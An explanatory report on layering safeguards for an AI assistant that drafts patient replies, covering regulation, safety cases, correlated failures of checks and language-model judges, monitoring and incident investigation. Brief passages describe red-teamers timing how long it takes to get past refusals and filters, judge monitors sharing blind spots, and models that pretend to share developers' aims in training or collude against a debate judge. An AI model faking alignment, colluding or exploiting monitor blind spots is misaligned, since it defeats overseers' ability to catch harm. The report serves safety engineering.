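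*Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, confirms that AI in medical devices falls under the later date. Hospitals may still find the old date, August 2026, in recent guidance such as *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a guide for healthcare facilities published in June. The guide also cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their new duties, so the extra time may be welcome.

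Whether the group's assistant counts as high-risk depends mostly on whether it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Under the new regulation, AI whose failure would endanger health counts as a safety component of a product, but AI used only for convenience or efficiency, in ways unrelated to safety, does not. The high-risk rules probably do not cover a tool that confirms appointments, but they may well cover one that tells patients how many tablets to take.

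A system already on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, the provider and the authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. The European Union also plans to reduce some duties where product law already gives equal protection. A supplier could sell an assistant in early 2028 and not have to meet Article 9 for years. A clinic should therefore ask for the risk assessment in its contract.

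### Making a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help an inexperienced person cause large-scale harm. The main claim is that, with the safeguards in place, the expected harm stays below a threshold, T.

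The imaginary developer trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, filters its input and output, checks users' identities and bans repeat offenders. It then pays testers to get past these safeguards and records how long they take to get each harmful answer. A mathematical model combines those times with estimates of how much effort people would spend on an attack and how likely they would be to succeed. The developer calculates the risk with the assistant available and subtracts the risk that would exist without it.

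The clinic also has to subtract the harmful mistakes its clinicians would make without the assistant. If clinicians writing every reply themselves would make 20 a month, an assistant that leaves 14.4 makes patients safer. If they would make only five, the assistant adds more than nine a month. The clinic therefore can't judge its total without measuring how often its staff made harmful mistakes before they used the assistant.

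Clymer and colleagues also partly avoid the weakness of multiplying separate miss rates. In their main test, the testers face all the safeguards together except account bans, so the result reflects any weaknesses those safeguards share. The developer measures the bans separately and adds the time a user would lose to them.

The argument depends on several assumptions, each stated as a claim that needs evidence. For example, the test requests must represent real ones, the testers must be at least as capable as the people they imitate, and the model must behave the same way in tests as in use. The developer promises to keep testing after release and to act before the estimated risk passes T. Because repairs take time (a month in the example), the developer also estimates the risk over that month if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

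A safety case for the group's assistant could be much shorter:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Patients receive no more than 15 harmful replies a month | The claims below, combined in the event tree |
| No more than 2% of drafts are harmful | Clinicians' ratings of a random sample |
| The policy prevents at least 40% of harmful drafts | Trial drafts for messages that the policy reserves for staff, which nobody sends |
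| The check misses no more than 30% of the rest | Known harmful drafts that testers send through it |
| Clinicians miss no more than 40% of the harmful drafts that the check passes | Planted errors that the check has already passed |
| Staff notice a broken check within three days | An unannounced drill |

The last claim is about limiting the damage from a missing layer. The group sends 14.4 harmful replies in a normal month. Without the check, that rises by 33.6 a month, so a three-day failure would add about 3.4 and bring the total to 17.8. If nobody noticed for a month, the total would be 48, far over the group's limit. Even to withstand a three-day failure, the group needs a lower starting figure, a faster alarm or a rule that drafting stops when the check does.

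### Whether a numerical limit is too precise

A limit of 15 can make the group's knowledge look more exact than it is. Suppose the check's true miss rate could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and the clinicians' anywhere from 30% to 50%. The total could then be as low as 7.2 or as high as 24, even if the other figures are right. A manager who approves the tool because 14.4 is below 15 has learned very little from the comparison, and may also be tempted to adjust a doubtful estimate until the total meets the limit. The example by Clymer and colleagues has the same problem, because its model relies partly on experts' opinions about how attackers behave.

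The usual reply is that people who refuse to use numbers still have to guess. A committee that calls the risk "low" has assumed something about how often clinicians miss errors, but nobody else can see or correct that assumption. People can discover that a number is wrong, and the calculation shows which estimate matters most. Clymer and colleagues also aim for cautious bounds instead of best guesses. By that standard, the group would compare 24 with its limit, find that it had not shown the tool to be safe enough, and either improve a layer or collect better data.

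The reply is more useful for comparing designs than for deciding whether the total number of harmful replies is acceptable. Across the range of estimates, losing the check multiplies harmful replies by 2.5 to 5, so the group can be confident that the check is worth protecting. It has much less reason to be confident that patients receive fewer than 15 harmful replies a month, especially because the calculation still assumes that the layers fail independently.

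## Measuring whether the layers fail together

The estimate of 14.4 harmful replies a month for the group of practices assumes that the output check and the clinicians fail independently. Without that assumption, the calculation is:

joint miss rate = check's miss rate × clinicians' miss rate on the drafts that the check missed

Suppose the group measured the clinicians' 40% miss rate with planted errors that had never gone through the check. If clinicians actually miss 70% of the harmful drafts that the check passes, 25.2 of those 36 drafts reach patients each month. That is far over the group's limit of 15, although neither layer has become worse.

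### Why layers miss the same errors

Some errors are hard for everybody, and this alone could explain the 70%. In this invented breakdown, 30 of the 120 harmful drafts that reach the check contain subtle errors:

| Kind of error | Drafts | Check misses | Clinicians then miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 9 (10%) | 2.25 (25%) |
| Subtle | 30 | 27 (90%) | 22.95 (85%) |
| All | 120 | 36 (30%) | 25.2 (70%) |

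If clinicians read all 120 drafts, they would miss 48, or 40%. But the check removes most of the plain errors, so three-quarters of the harmful drafts that reach the clinicians contain subtle errors.

A formula from Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article about AI systems that write, protect and attack software, gives the same result. Let *a*(*x*) be the probability that the check misses error *x*, and *c*(*x*) the probability that a clinician misses it. If the layers are independent for any particular error, then:

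joint miss rate = mean of *a* × mean of *c* + Cov(*a*, *c*)

The covariance, Cov(*a*, *c*), is positive when both layers do worse on the same errors. Here it is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.09, or 21%. Multiplying the two averages leaves out the covariance and gives 12%.

Shared training can have a similar effect when one language model checks another's work. A model is likely to treat its own typical flaws as normal, so it may not flag them when reviewing. Using a second model from a different company only partly solves the problem, because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet measured it across writing, protecting and attacking software together.

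An out-of-date medicine list can also cause both the check and the clinician to miss an error. A clinician may review a draft less carefully because the check has passed it. Testing the two separately can't reveal this change in her review, because it happens only when they work together.

### A study of stacked checks

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often several automated checks miss the same dangerous actions by AI agents. The study used 1,119 proposed actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer had 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of an action. The others were four language models acting as judges. These are the results for the rules with one judge, and for that judge with another:

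| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

The rules and the judge missed about as many actions together as multiplication predicts. The two judges missed nearly five times as many.

Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers, *n*:

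*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If two layers are independent, their joint miss rate is *g*², so *n* is 2. For the rules and the judge, *g* = √(0.134 × 0.105) ≈ 0.119 and *n* = ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119 ≈ 2.06. For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer.

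Adding more judges did not help much. When only outright blocks counted as catches, all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 independent layers. A fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, overlapped with the others about as much as they overlapped with one another.

The evidence that judges fail together is stronger than the evidence that rules and judges fail independently. The rules and the judge had only seven joint misses, so their true joint miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang also formally tested for independence and could not establish it. All the actions came from the project that built the rule layer, and its team had added rules when some of the test cases exposed gaps.

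Every layer missed most of the 558 risky commands from another team, and the misses of the rules and judges were only about halfway between total overlap and independence. Attackers who adapt to the safeguards can also do more damage than these averages suggest.

### What a layer adds to the others

A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of how much it added to other layers. When only outright blocks counted as catches, the rules missed 13.9% of the dangerous actions and the four judges missed an average of 13.3%. Yang then took every group of three judges and added either the rules or the remaining judge. On average, the rules stopped about 21 actions that the three judges had missed, while the fourth judge stopped five or six.

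Improving one layer may also leave the whole stack no safer. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but groups of three judges already stopped every action that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions, but it stopped two or three that each group of judges had missed. The clinic's developers should therefore start with the harmful drafts that get past every layer and ask which layer could most easily catch them.

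Several conclusions depended on whether sending an action to a person for review counted as catching it. A judge could block an action, allow it, allow it with a warning, or send it for review. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. It missed 9.8% of the dangerous actions if only a block counts as a catch, but 1.4% if a review also counts, which would make it the most accurate layer in the study. Adding it to the other three judges seemed to catch 21 more dangerous actions, but it had sent eight of those for review rather than blocking them.

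Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the scoring method, and each time, counting requests for review as catches favoured the judge that made the most requests. The right scoring method depends on what happens after a request, and the study included no people to respond. The clinic could settle this for its own tool by following each handoff until the patient has a safe answer.

The study could not determine why the judges failed together. Some actions may be hard for any layer to recognise, or the judges may have something in common, such as similar training, that makes them misread the same actions. The cause matters to a developer because replacing one judge might help if the judges share a weakness, but would help less if the actions are hard for any layer to recognise.

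To separate the explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of layers outside the pair under study that missed it. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the pairs' extra joint failures, depending on which layers contributed to the score and how Yang counted reviews. If only judges set the score, an action may look difficult just because the judges share a blind spot. If the rules contribute too, the score partly reflects what is hard for pattern matching, which is a poor guide to what is hard for a judge.

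Yang also tested whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, explained the overlap. Disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than other dangerous commands did, but the test included very few joint failures.

### A person and a check on the same commands

Yang's study had no human reviewer, but the counts from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allow the same calculation for a person and a check:

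| | Check caught the command | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester missed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The check missed 116 commands, or 11.0%, and the testers missed 86.4%. If they had failed independently, both would have missed 0.110 × 0.864, or 9.5%, which is about 100 commands. In fact, both missed 110, or 10.4%. Adding a tester to the check would therefore have stopped six more commands, instead of the 16 expected if they failed independently.

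The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked but 5.2% of those it missed. If every command were a separate case, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. But many testers may have seen the same command, which would make the result less certain.

The formula for *n* gives 1.92 here, which is misleading because it looks close to two independent layers. When layers have unequal miss rates, *n* is above 1 even if the worse layer fails every time the better one does. Its lowest possible value is ln(lower miss rate) / ln(*g*), which is 1.88 for the testers and the check, so 1.92 is only about a third of the way from total overlap to independence. Anyone who reports *n* should also report this minimum.

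Anthropic did not have the testers review actions that the check had already passed, so the 10.4% doesn't include any effect of testers being less careful because a check exists. A system that uses the check and human review in sequence could do worse.

### Fault trees and common causes

The clinic can look for shared weaknesses before it has any data. One way is to draw a fault tree, which reverses the event tree by starting with the harm and working backwards to its causes. This one has invented causes for a wrong dose:

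```
Wrong dose reaches the patient (all three must happen)
├── Draft contains a wrong dose (either cause is enough)
│   ├── Model misreads the record
│   └── Medicine list is out of date
├── Output check passes the draft (either cause is enough)
│   ├── Check has no rule for the error
│   └── Medicine list is out of date
└── Clinician approves the draft (either cause is enough)
    ├── Clinician reads too quickly
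    └── Medicine list is out of date
```

The tree seems to require three failures, but the out-of-date list appears in every branch and can cause the harm by itself. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables or weakens several layers at once. If *L* is the out-of-date list and *A*, *B* and *C* are the other causes, the whole tree simplifies to:

*L*, or (*A* and *B* and *C*)

Suppose that *A* happens in 1% of drafts, *B* in 10%, *C* in 20% and *L* in 0.1%. Someone treating the branches as independent would multiply 1.1%, 10.1% and 20.1% and expect about two wrong doses in 10,000 drafts. The correct figure is about 12, because an out-of-date list causes ten on its own. Halving the number of out-of-date lists would prevent five of the 12, whereas halving the number of clinicians who read too quickly would prevent only one.

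The tree shows a common cause only if the team thinks of it and gives it the same name in each branch. If one person writes "old list" and another writes "wrong data", the team may not notice that they mean the same thing. Shared difficulty is also hard to show in the tree, because a subtle error makes each layer more likely to fail without making failure certain.

When engineers can't list every shared cause, they often estimate the effect with a beta factor. This number, β, is the share of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layers. For two similar layers that each fail with probability *p*:

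probability that both fail = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]²

For example, the clinic might run its output check on two servers, each down 1% of the time. If 10% of that downtime comes from a shared cause, such as a bad update, the probability that both are down at once is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)², or about 11 in 10,000. If they failed independently, it would be 1 in 10,000. Adding a third identical server would hardly help, because the bad update would disable it too. The clinic would gain more by updating one server a day before the other.

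Choosing β is the hard part because a team with little data can easily pick a figure that is too low. The formula also suits two servers better than it suits a check and a clinician, which fail at different rates and for different reasons.

### Design diversity in software

Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer takes the majority answer. The method works best if the programs rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million random inputs.

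*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports that the versions were individually very reliable, but more than one failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Although the programmers had worked without contact, they had the same specification and had struggled with the same geometry.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown mathematically that variation in difficulty is enough to cause this, as in the example with plain and subtle errors. Their model assumed that each team was free to work as it liked. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to teams that have to use different methods. They found that this requirement reduces joint failures, because inputs hard for one method may be easy for another.

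Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, adds that forced diversity could in theory do better than independence. Suppose that half of the clinic's harmful drafts contain a wrong dose and half overlook a symptom:

| Layer | Misses wrong doses | Misses overlooked symptoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose-matching software | 5% | 95% | 50% |
| Clinician | 60% | 20% | 40% |
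| Both | 3% | 19% | 11% |

Multiplying the layers' average miss rates predicts a joint miss rate of 20%. The actual rate is 11% because each layer is good at catching what the other often misses, which makes the covariance between their miss rates negative.

### The experiment with AI-written programs

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, using the same specification and a million random inputs. They made 69 attempts using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an initial test of 200 cases.

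At least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on the same inputs. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

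Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Part of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of single-program failures. Voting could not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. The experiment used only one specification, so other tasks might give quite different figures.

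In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems, using five languages and three ways of wording the request. On average, a single program passed every test 88% of the time, and voting among five programs raised that to 91%. That gain was 44% of the improvement that independent programs would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

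Using different models reduced the overlap more than changing the language did, and rewording the request made almost no difference. The programs also failed together more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted number. This is bad for safety because unusual cases are often where a developer wants a second layer.

Independence doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Votes among programs from a single model were right more often than votes among programs from different models (94% against 91% for groups of five), possibly because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial screening. Nogueira and colleagues left out very easy and very hard problems, and most of their models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current coding assistants.

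### Shared failures among alignment techniques

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* applies the same reasoning to alignment techniques, which are methods of making AI systems behave as people intend. If ten techniques each failed 10% of the time and were independent, they would all fail once in ten billion times. If they always failed together, the system would fail 10% of the time, the same as with one technique.

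To judge which case is closer to the truth, the paper compares seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three relatively cheap techniques turned out to share five of the seven weaknesses:

- training on people's ratings of a model's answers
- training on another model's ratings
- using a weaker model to train a stronger one

All three might fail if a model only pretended to share its developers' aims during training. They also work only if judging an answer is easier than producing it.

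Other techniques complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's deception. But debate might fail if both systems colluded against the judge. Representation engineering changes a model's internal patterns that correspond to ideas such as honesty. It doesn't depend on two systems competing, though a deceptive model might evade it. The paper finds only one condition that clearly threatens both techniques: a model behaves well in training but applies what it learned dangerously elsewhere.

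The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses to one that fails less often but shares the weaknesses of existing methods. That follows from the mathematics, but the paper compares the techniques using theoretical judgement, not measurements. Techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail at the same time, since one might withstand a moderately deceptive model that defeats the other. The paper calls its analysis exploratory. Its table is still a useful template for a clinic, which could in an afternoon list its own layers down one side and possible causes of failure along the top.

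### Making the layers more independent

A clinic can reduce the overlap between layers in several ways, but each has a cost:

| Step | Shared weakness it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put fixed rules beside a model judge | Shared training | Someone must write the rules and keep them up to date |
| Use a judge from another company | Some shared training | A second contract and a second set of tests |
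| Give the reviewer a separate source of facts | Missing information | Another data connection, or a call to the pharmacy |
| Have the reviewer decide before she sees the check's verdict | Relaxing because a check exists | More time for each draft |
| Have outsiders write some of the tests | The developers' misunderstandings | The outsiders have to learn how the clinic works |

Yang's results support fixed rules most strongly, but only for dangers that the rules cover. The standard rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they did not target. A layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two layers fail independently. Extra false alarms would also leave clinicians with more replies to write themselves.

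A judge from another company is a weaker remedy. Mixing models helped with program voting, but the DeepSeek judge overlapped heavily with its competitors. Before paying for a second judge, the clinic should test it on flawed drafts that its present checks missed. If the judge catches few of them, the money would be better spent on a pharmacist's time.

The group also has to measure whether these steps work. It could send 200 known harmful drafts through the check, then show all 200 to clinicians as if they were ordinary drafts that had passed. Counting the drafts caught by both layers, by only one and by neither would give the same kind of table as the tester study. If both layers missed 42 drafts, the joint miss rate would be 21%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 27%. That would rule out the 12% expected from multiplying the layers' separate miss rates. Clinicians would need nearly seven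 hours to read the drafts.

For a coding assistant, Ghanem suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses the assistant's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by somebody else. If a reviewing model misses 30% of the assistant's flaws but 15% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and multiplying the assistant's flaw rate by 15% would give only half the actual risk. This test is more expensive than one that uses only planted flaws, because the developers need people to find the assistant's flaws first.

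Such tests can't confirm very low joint miss rates. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent when software has to be extremely reliable. By the rule of three, even showing that two layers jointly miss fewer than one harmful draft in 10,000 would require testing 30,000 harmful drafts without a joint miss.

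The smaller test needs repeating when the model changes, but the group may not notice the change. In Yang's study, the supplier ran 50 of one judge's 112 batches on a different version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the change showed only in the version record.

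## Monitoring the tool and investigating failures

Monitoring an AI tool means keeping records while it is in use and having someone examine them regularly. For example, a clinic that doesn't record which model version produced each draft can't tell when its supplier has changed the model. If a patient is hurt, investigators need the same records to work out what happened.

### What to record

| Record | What the clinic can learn from it |
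|---|---|
| The patient's message, the draft and the reply as sent | What the model got wrong and what the clinician changed |
| Each flag, its reason and what happened next | Whether handoffs get an answer, and how quickly |
| Overrides, when someone ignores a flag or switches a check off | Whether the check raises too many false alarms |
| Edits and rejections | Which errors clinicians find |
| Near misses | Which layers failed before one succeeded |
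| Versions of the model, instructions, check and policy | What changed shortly before a problem |

The draft and the sent reply have to be separate entries. If the software overwrites the draft with the clinician's edited version, nobody can later see the error she corrected.

A near miss is an error that could have hurt someone but didn't, either because a later safeguard caught it or by luck. When a clinician deletes a doubled dose from a draft, she has caught an error that the output check missed, and the check's programmers won't find out unless she reports it. A button beside each draft marked "could have caused harm" would let her report it in a second or two.

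### When the number of flags falls

Suppose the output check flagged 95 drafts last month and only 68 this month. The model may be writing fewer harmful drafts, or the check may be missing more of them. The total depends on both:

flags = harmful drafts × (1 − miss rate) + acceptable drafts × false alarm rate

These invented figures are for a clinic with 4,000 drafts a month and a false alarm rate of 1%:

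| | Harmful drafts | Check's miss rate | Flags | Harmful drafts that reach clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 80 | 30% | 95 | 24 |
| This month, if the model has improved | 40 | 30% | 68 | 12 |
| This month, if the check is failing | 80 | 65% | 67 | 52 |

Both explanations predict almost the same number of flags, but under one, half as many harmful drafts reach clinicians as before, and under the other, more than twice as many do. To tell them apart, the clinic can send the same 50 harmful test drafts through the check every week. A working check would stop about 35 of them, while the failing one would stop 17 or 18. The clinic also needs people to read some of the drafts that passed, because a new model may make errors that the test set doesn't include.

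A fall in the number of edits is just as ambiguous, because the drafts may be better or clinicians may be reading them less carefully. Planting errors in some drafts and checking whether clinicians correct them can help show which it is.

### A pilot in which doctors rated their own notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to sample a tool's output. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis tried an ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The physicians evaluated 356 (4.7%) of the 7,545 notes it produced.

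For each note, the physician looked for four types of error and rated the severity of any she found from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potentially serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected the error). One error rated 4 was an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not proposed. Filling in the form took a median of 38 seconds.

| Type of error | Notes affected | Notes with a rating of 4 or 5 |
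|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination, meaning false information that nobody had discussed | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion, such as attributing a spouse's medicine to the patient | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias that might lead to unfair treatment | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

Nineteen notes (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common type of error, but hallucinations were about twice as likely to be serious. The errors were counted in drafts before any editing, so the figures don't show how many reached patients' records.

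With 356 notes, the 95% confidence interval for the 5.3% figure is about 3% to 8%. The way the notes were chosen is a bigger problem than chance variation. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and rated notes from their own consultations. The researchers asked each physician for 20 ratings, ten on each of two days, but the median was 11. They don't describe any random selection, so physicians could apparently choose which notes to skip.

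An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. Physicians rate half of the acceptable drafts but only a quarter of the bad ones, because correcting a bad draft leaves them no time for the form. They would rate 450 acceptable drafts and 25 bad ones, so the reported rate of serious errors would be 5.3% when the true rate was 10%. If they were instead twice as likely to rate a bad draft as an acceptable one, perhaps because bad drafts annoyed them, a true rate of only 2.7% would produce the same 5.3%.

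A physician also can't report an error she hasn't noticed. If she forgot that the patient mentioned losing weight, she won't report that the note omits it.

The supplier's software also measured the percentage of words that physicians changed. Across the 960 notes with this figure, the median was 9%, and physicians left 14.9% of the notes unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. A physician who changes 2% of the words may be getting excellent drafts or may barely be reading them. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of both heavily edited and unedited notes, since a change in either could be an early sign that physicians are reviewing drafts differently.

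### Choosing the sample at random

To avoid the selection problem, the clinic's software should pick the drafts at random, and someone other than the clinician who handled them should rate them. The study of discharge notes in Seoul used separate raters, but they rated past cases rather than a sample of daily work. For a scribe, Taylor and colleagues propose that several reviewers compare notes with transcripts of the consultations, which would also reveal omitted details that the doctor had forgotten.

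At the clinic, the rater would see the patient's message, the record, the draft and the reply that was sent. Scoring the draft and the reply separately would measure both the model and the clinician's review. The sample should include rejected drafts and handoffs, because sampling only sent replies would make the model look better than it is.

The clinic may want to read more of the drafts that could do the most damage. Suppose 400 of its 4,000 monthly drafts change how a patient takes a medicine. The rater reads 100 of these and finds five harmful, then reads 100 of the other 3,600 and finds one. The estimate for the whole month has to weight each group by its size:

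400 × 5% + 3,600 × 1% = 56 harmful drafts, or 1.4%

Simply adding the samples together would give six in 200, or 3%, more than double the correct estimate.

### Investigating a failure in order

Suppose a patient faints after following a reply that told her to take two tablets. The clinic first makes sure that she is safe and stops the tool from sending similar advice. IT staff may want to restore an earlier version immediately, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but they should copy the records first. They need the original draft because the model may answer the same message differently if they run it again.

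Next, the investigators build a timeline. It should begin well before the patient's message, with the last change to the model, the instructions, the check or the rota. For this patient, the important entries might be an update to the check on Tuesday, the draft at 9:03 on Thursday, and the clinician's approval at 11:40, nine seconds after she opened the draft.

The investigators then ask three questions about each layer:

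- Was it present? The check may have been switched off for the update.
- Could it have caught the error? A check without a rule for doubled doses would have passed the draft even when working perfectly.
- Was it working? The check may have had the right rule but crashed before applying it.

Each answer requires a different repair. Turning a check back on won't help if it has no rule for the error. If the clinic has kept the old version of the check, its programmers can run the saved draft through it to find out which answer is right.

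Finally, the investigators ask why the organisation allowed the gap. If the check lacked a rule, they need to know whether anyone had reported a doubled dose before, who received the report, and what else that person had to do that week.

### Barrier analysis and CAST

The three questions are a form of barrier analysis, in which investigators list everything that should have prevented an accident and find out why it didn't. A 2019 presentation from the US Department of Energy (DOE) includes a worksheet for recording what the barriers were, how each performed, why it failed and how it affected the accident. In one example, a pipefitter is at risk from a 13,200-volt cable. The engineering drawings should have protected him, but they were preliminary and didn't show the cable, so nobody knew it was there.

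The department's later standard, DOE (2024), lists barrier analysis as one of four commonly used methods. Another is change analysis, which looks for what was different when the failure occurred. This is useful for AI tools because suppliers update them often.

Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is the counterpart of STPA for accidents that have already happened. For every person or organisation that had some control, investigators record their safety responsibilities, their unsafe actions, the circumstances, and the mistaken beliefs that made those actions seem reasonable.

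MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies the method to a Comair flight that took off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The runway was too short, but nothing on the aircraft had failed. A barrier analysis would probably find that the crew didn't use the airport signs or compare their compass with the runway heading, and that the controller didn't notice where they were.

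The CAST analysis explains why. Construction had changed the route to the runway, so the crew's chart was wrong. The airport had faxed Comair a notice, but Comair left it out of the crew's flight papers because it wrongly assumed the airport's recorded broadcast included all such notices. The controller was tired and doing two jobs, and managers had ignored requests for more staff. Comair had no set procedure for confirming the runway by compass.

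Barrier analysis is quicker and gives the clinic a list of things to repair. It can miss harm that arises when every barrier works as designed, as with the unanswered message about a tight chest. It also examines barriers one at a time, so investigators must look separately for common-cause failures, such as those caused by an outdated medicine list.

CAST is better at finding misunderstandings between organisations, but it takes longer and depends on people's accounts of what they believed. People may misremember, or choose their words carefully if they expect a lawsuit. Like STPA, CAST misses anyone left out of the control structure, and it doesn't estimate which missing safeguard would have been most likely to stop the harm. The clinic could use barrier analysis for every near miss and save CAST for serious injuries and for errors that recur after a fix.

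### "The user should have checked"

If an investigation of the doubled dose stops at the clinician's mistake in approving the reply, the check will still lack a rule for this error, and the next clinician will face the same queue. The investigators also know which draft was wrong, while she saw it as one of 200. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes advise investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job, and to ask why each action made sense at the time.

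In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the Data & Society institute, argues that a person in an automated system can be blamed for an accident despite having had little control over it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

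One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, and they misjudged it because that tank stayed full. Managers had also kept the plant running for weeks after learning about the clogged filters that set off the accident.

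A clinician's approval can work the same way. If the supplier can always point to her signature, it has less reason to improve the check, and managers have less reason to give her more time. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, makes a similar point about companies that have experienced staff sign off on AI's work. It mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by their junior colleagues.

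Hospital investigations often stop too early even when no AI is involved. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites research by Kellogg and colleagues, who found that hospital investigations most often led to training and reminders about policy, and rarely to a redesigned process. Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, observes that analyses in health care often focus on the errors of front-line staff.

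Reviewers may become careless if nobody holds them responsible, and a clinician who has enough time but approves every draft unread should answer for it. When a clinician misses an error, the clinic can find out whether her mistake was unusual by planting similar errors in drafts her colleagues review. If they miss 40% of the planted errors under the same conditions, disciplining her won't make patients much safer, but if they miss 2%, the clinic has good reason to look at her work in particular.

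### The Tessa chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. It advised the public directly, with no professional reviewing its replies, so it had one fewer layer of safeguards than the clinic's assistant. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, added Tessa to its website in February 2022 and withdrew it on 30 May 2023.

The original design was cautious. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes eight scripted conversations for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not yet have one. The chatbot could choose between prewritten replies, partly by using AI to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative, but it could not write new ones.

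Even a chatbot that followed scripts made mistakes. When one user answered its request for a small healthy eating goal with "Don't eat", it told her to pat herself on the back. The researchers found such replies by reading the transcripts every month. Seven reviewers covered 52,129 user comments over six months, in no more than 60 hours in total. The researchers warned that these reviews must continue after a program is finished, because later changes can introduce new problems.

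Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that in 2022 Cass, the supplier of the Tessa chatbot, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which let Tessa write its own answers. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Liz Thompson, the head of NEDA, said Cass had never told the charity about it and NEDA would not have approved it.

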